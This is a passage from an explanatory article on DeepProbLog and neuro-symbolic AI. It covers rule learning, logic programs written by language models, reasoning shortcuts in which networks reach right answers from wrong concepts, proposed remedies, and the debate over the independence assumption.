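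Rules and concepts are harder to learn together because each normally helps to determine the other. When the rule for addition is known, a sum of 0 shows that both digits are 0. The system might instead have to learn the rule too, as a table that gives a result for each pair of digits. A network that read every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3 would then still fit every label, as long as the table swapped the same two digits. There are about 3.6 million ways to rename the ten digits, and each has a table that fits every label. Early in training, even the correct rule fits the labels poorly because the network misreads the digits.

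Maene and De Raedt tested this harder setting with sequences of handwritten 0s and 1s. Each sequence was labelled only by whether it followed a hidden pattern, and the system had to learn both to read the digits and to apply the pattern. They first trained the digit reader on 20 labelled images, partly to rule out such confusions. The table gives average scores and their spread over ten runs, where 100 is the best possible score.

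| Hidden pattern | DeepSoftLog | Recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 01, repeated | 83.9 ± 25.9 | 77.6 ± 15.1 |
| Exactly one 1 | 87.0 ± 7.2 | 61.6 ± 10.1 |
| An even number of 1s | 56.1 ± 16.0 | 50.1 ± 1.4 |

DeepSoftLog did better on average, but its results varied widely and it barely learned the third pattern, although it had only two digits to read.

Maene and Tsamoura (2025), in *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence*, have since changed how such matches combine and report results up to 42 percent higher than those of DeepSoftLog and similar systems. But Cui, Chionh and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, still describe training neural theorem provers as a significant challenge. In 2024, Marra and colleagues listed rule learning as an open problem because existing methods mostly worked in particular domains and needed a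 template or sketch from the user.

### Programs written by language models

Large language models may make rules easier to obtain. De Raedt told Demers in 2025 that he had once become pessimistic about program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. He said language models now do it "very well though not perfect yet", which he had never believed would happen in his lifetime.

Researchers already use language models to write logic programs. In *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), the language model DeepSeek turns a drone operator's plain-language request into a probabilistic logic program. The model can use the compiler's syntax error messages to improve its code, but a program that compiles may still describe the wrong mission.

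Improving the structure of a model's code can even make its answers less accurate. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes a small model trained to solve school mathematics problems with Prolog, the logic programming language on which ProbLog builds. One version wrote correctly structured programs 92.5 percent of the time, but its answers were less accurate than those of a version that reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the final calculation.

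The most informative error rates for probabilistic programs come from languages other than ProbLog. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs in such languages from short descriptions. Between 15 and 47 percent of the programs that ran were statistically wrong. A typical error is to assume that counts vary less than they do. Unit tests, which check code on a few cases with known results, caught none of the faulty programs. Models that received test results repaired their programs less well than models that received no feedback, because a passed test wrongly suggested that the program was correct.

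Checking calibration, which means comparing a program's probabilities with the data, worked much better. With this feedback, GPT-5.1's success rate at repairs rose from 33 to 92 percent. *RefineStat* (2025) similarly keeps only generated programs that pass statistical diagnostics.

Such checks may be less effective for DeepProbLog, because a network that trains through a wrong program can adapt to it, as Scallop's did with the leaves. Good predictions are then weak evidence that the rules are right. De Raedt also told Demers that it would be "cool" to use language models to build reliable proof systems, but that this was "not happening yet". Language models have since become much better at writing proofs that a separate program can check. However, such a check only shows that a conclusion follows from the rules, which may themselves be wrong. The one-line program for addition is easy to verify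 by reading it. The decision tree for leaves also looks reasonable on paper, but its weakness became clear only when people compared the predicted features with the photographs.

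## Whether the explanations can be trusted

Scallop's network often identified the right plant after misidentifying features of its leaf, so a list of those features would have been a false explanation of a correct answer. The same can happen in DeepProbLog. The case for DeepProbLog's explanations assumes that the answer follows from a proof, that the facts in the proof mean what their names indicate, and that a person can follow the proof.

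### What a proof explains

Every proof is valid, but DeepProbLog's answer adds up all of them, so any one may be only part of the reason. Suppose a network gives each of two images a probability of 0.6 of being a 1 and 0.4 of being a 7. The possible sums then have these probabilities:

| Sum | Readings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 8 | 1 + 7 or 7 + 1 | 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 |
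| 14 | 7 + 7 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The system answers 8, although the most probable reading of each image is a 1. The two proofs, "1 + 7" and "7 + 1", each contribute half of the answer's probability. A user who saw only "1 + 7" would think the network had distinguished the images, but it gave both the same probabilities. The problem shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

A proof does not explain why the network output 0.6. Marra, Genevès and colleagues agree with De Raedt on this in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026). They write that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not show how the network produced its symbols. They suggest adding methods that trace the network's internal workings.

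Marra and colleagues also argue that these models are usually interpretable by design, if the reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and the program. A user can then find the misread symbol behind a wrong answer and correct it. This is plausible for a sum of two digits, but they report no study in which people tried it. The experiments described below measure how accurate the concepts are, not how well users understand the proofs.

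### Right answers from wrong concepts

The premise about names has drawn the most criticism. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In the simplest case, let g stand for the true concepts in an input, α(g) for the concepts the network reports, and β for the program that turns concepts into a label. The network has learned a shortcut if

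β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data,

but α(g) differs from g for at least one of them.

For example, a system might have to decide whether two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, show different digits (the XOR function). Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The system still labels every pair correctly, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ. Given a 0 followed by a 1, its proof would be "the first image is a 1 and the second is a 0, so they differ". The proof is valid, but both of its facts are false. More examples of the same task would not help, because the swapped reading fits all of them.

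van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on this task 20 times, maximizing the probability of the correct label as DeepProbLog does. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, and 11 of them swapped the digits.

Single-digit addition doesn't have this problem if the training data include all pairs of digits and one network reads both images. Let f(a) be the network's reading of the digit a. Two images of the same digit have the label 2a, so a network that fits the labels must satisfy

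f(a) + f(a) = 2a, and therefore f(a) = a.

DeepProbLog's program for MNIST addition uses a single network to read both images, so the ten pairs of equal digits rule out every possible confusion between digits. Its success on this task is therefore weak evidence that it would find the right concepts on other tasks.

Marconato and colleagues showed that a shared reader helps prevent shortcuts. When one network instead read both images together, it could, for instance, output "0 and 3" for every pair that adds up to 3. Among 30 such DeepProbLog runs that fit the labels almost perfectly, 96.7 percent had learned a shortcut, compared with none when the reader was shared.

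### Shortcuts in DeepProbLog

A shared reader is not enough when the training data leave out some combinations. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, covering these eight sums in both orders:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

A network can get all of these right while misreading every digit. It could read 0 and 5 as a 2, read 1, 2, 6 and 7 as a 4, and read 3, 4, 8 and 9 as a 6. Then 0 + 6 becomes 2 + 4, 3 + 9 becomes 6 + 6, and so on. If someone later showed it a 0 and a 1, it would answer 6. In total, 36 ways of reading the ten digits fit all eight sums, and only one is correct. (Marconato and colleagues incorrectly give the number as 49.)

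DeepProbLog had F1 scores of 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 100. In its best run on the sums, DeepProbLog used only three digits, as in the example above. Poor training might explain some of its errors, because it had not fitted the sums perfectly, but a rival method called semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums and only 0.2 on the digits.

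The other main test used real driving scenes. A network had to recognize 21 yes-or-no concepts in each video frame, such as a red light or a person on the road, and a program used them to derive which of four actions the car could take. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same set of concepts regardless of the image. The concepts are also hard to recognize, since even a network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3, but that is still about 21 points higher than DeepProbLog.

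Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine whether shortcuts exist: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the network's design. They consider the rules the main factor. If the rules allow several sets of concepts to produce the same label, the label cannot show which set is correct. Even accurate rules can allow this, as the rules of addition do.

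*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) found shortcuts in DeepProbLog even with exact inference and correct, detailed rules. Shortcuts also affect systems that use fuzzy logic or apply the rules only as a penalty during training, so the problem is not specific to De Raedt's approach. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had observed shortcuts in early neuro-symbolic work, including the 2018 paper that introduced DeepProbLog.

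### Remedies and their costs

Using the same network to read each item requires nothing extra, but it only works when the input consists of separate items of the same kind, such as digits, and a street scene doesn't divide up so neatly.

Another remedy is to train on two tasks that use the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues tried this with only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets all three sums right. But it gives the product of 0 and 2 as 1, so labels for the products rule this reading out. DeepProbLog's score on the digits was 0.0 when it learned only sums, 37.6 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both. This method requires a second set of labels, and many problems may have no suitable second task.

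Developers can also require that a second network be able to reconstruct the image from the concepts and some information about style. This discourages the first network from giving different digits the same name, but the first network can still swap their names. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) count the possibilities for XOR with three digits when one network reads all three together. Requiring reconstruction reduces the number of mappings that fit the labels from 65,536 to 576, of which 575 are wrong.

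The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. The table shows how labeling affected DeepProbLog, both alone and combined with reconstruction or with an entropy penalty, which pushes the network to use all the values of a concept about equally often.

| Task | Added to training | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | entropy penalty | 98.1 | 0.1 |
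| Even and odd sums | labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Even and odd sums | labels, entropy penalty and reconstruction | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Driving | nothing | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving | concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Labels for the digits 4 and 9 are in theory enough to determine all the others, but they had no effect until Marconato and colleagues added the entropy penalty. In the driving test, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. They did not help with left turns, because many frames had incorrect labels for the relevant concepts.

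Marconato, Teso and Passerini found that, in the worst case, the number of labels needed to rule out every shortcut grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations. Needing concept labels also removes part of DeepProbLog's appeal, since it was meant to learn without them. Pretrained models could supply the labels, but Marra and colleagues warn that the system may inherit those models' mistakes. The 2025 overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues still lists finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem.

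*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, July 2026) proposes changing how the network and the logic connect. The method writes the program as a matrix in which each of the network's outputs corresponds to one logical statement, so when a rule is broken, the method directly corrects the output responsible.

Takemura and Inoue tested the new method on addition with the digits 0 to 4, at first with only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine 0 and 1 but leave three possible readings of the other digits. The method read 41.1 percent of the digits correctly, about the share of 0s and 1s in the test images. After they added 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, it reached 99.5 percent. An older system, NeurASP, did equally well.

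DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2 percent throughout. Shortcuts cannot explain this, because any network that fits the label for 0 + 0 must recognize a 0, and once the training data include 0 + 2, the sums determine all five digits. A result this far below chance suggests that something went wrong in the training or the implementation.

In another, more informative test, Takemura and Inoue gave the network no labelled 6s, so it had to learn them from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. DeepProbLog mostly did this and recognized none of the 6s. The new method recognized 92.3 percent of them, and DeepStochLog, which also comes from De Raedt's group, recognized 97.7 percent. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that they tested only simple logic programs on digit images.

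### The dispute over independence

A system that can't avoid a shortcut could at least show that several readings are possible. Some critics argue that DeepProbLog's usual design prevents this, because its network gives each concept a separate probability and the system treats the concepts as independent.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate the problem with a traffic light whose red and green lights must never be on together. If the probabilities are independent, the chance of breaking the rule is P(red) × P(green). To make this zero, the network has to be certain that one particular light is off. It cannot express "one of them is on, but I don't know which", because giving each light a probability of 0.5 leaves a 25 percent chance that both are on. They prove that this type of training generally pushes independent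 networks towards unjustified certainty.

Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the training data instead. Zuidberg Dos Martires is one of the developers of KLay, and the paper thanks De Raedt for his feedback. They point out that van Krieken and colleagues used only examples that obey the rule. They recreated the task in DeepProbLog, using an image of a 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off, and included examples that break the rule. The network then learned to read both lights almost perfectly. Without the rule-breaking examples, it predicted that both lights were off whatever the images showed. They also found that a network that assigned a joint probability to each combination of lights did worse, because it favoured a single combination for every input that obeyed the rule.

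van Krieken and colleagues replied that this version of the task contains no shortcut. The label "rule broken" has only one reading, two 1s, so it teaches the network what a 1 looks like, and the 0s follow from that. XOR has no such label. To express doubt about a 0 and a 1, an independent network would have to give each image a probability of 0.5 for each digit. All four combinations would then have a probability of 0.25, and the system would no longer know that the digits differ.

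A joint network can assign a probability of 0.5 to "0 and 1" and 0.5 to "1 and 0", which represents certainty that the digits differ but uncertainty about which is which. With a suitable training objective, using a joint network reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 55 points to 7. But on the traffic-light task, the same network read only 76 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 99.9 percent for the independent one. Its designers concede that a more expressive network also needs the right architecture, and they propose one in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025).

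Each side's claim holds for the cases it tested. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires show that assuming independence does no harm when the labels determine the concepts, and they accept that shortcuts are a complication. Both sides agree that DeepProbLog's language can express dependent concepts if the user adds more probabilistic facts. For XOR, the user could add the fact "the two digits are swapped" with a probability of 0.5 and apply it to both images. Marra and colleagues therefore call independence a modelling choice. However, the user has to foresee the ambiguity, and van Krieken and colleagues note that the programs in standard benchmarks don't include such facts.

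### What constraints guarantee

De Raedt's claims are compatible with most of these findings. He told Demers that finding the most likely proof can help explain an answer. He added that constraints on learning are "not a full explanation", but that the user at least knows the model "will obey certain regularities".

Those regularities hold between the concepts that the network reports and the system's answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time, but it gives the wrong reason. The error becomes dangerous if developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears during an emergency, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the program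 lets the ambulance drive on. A formal check of the program would find no fault, because the program followed every rule.
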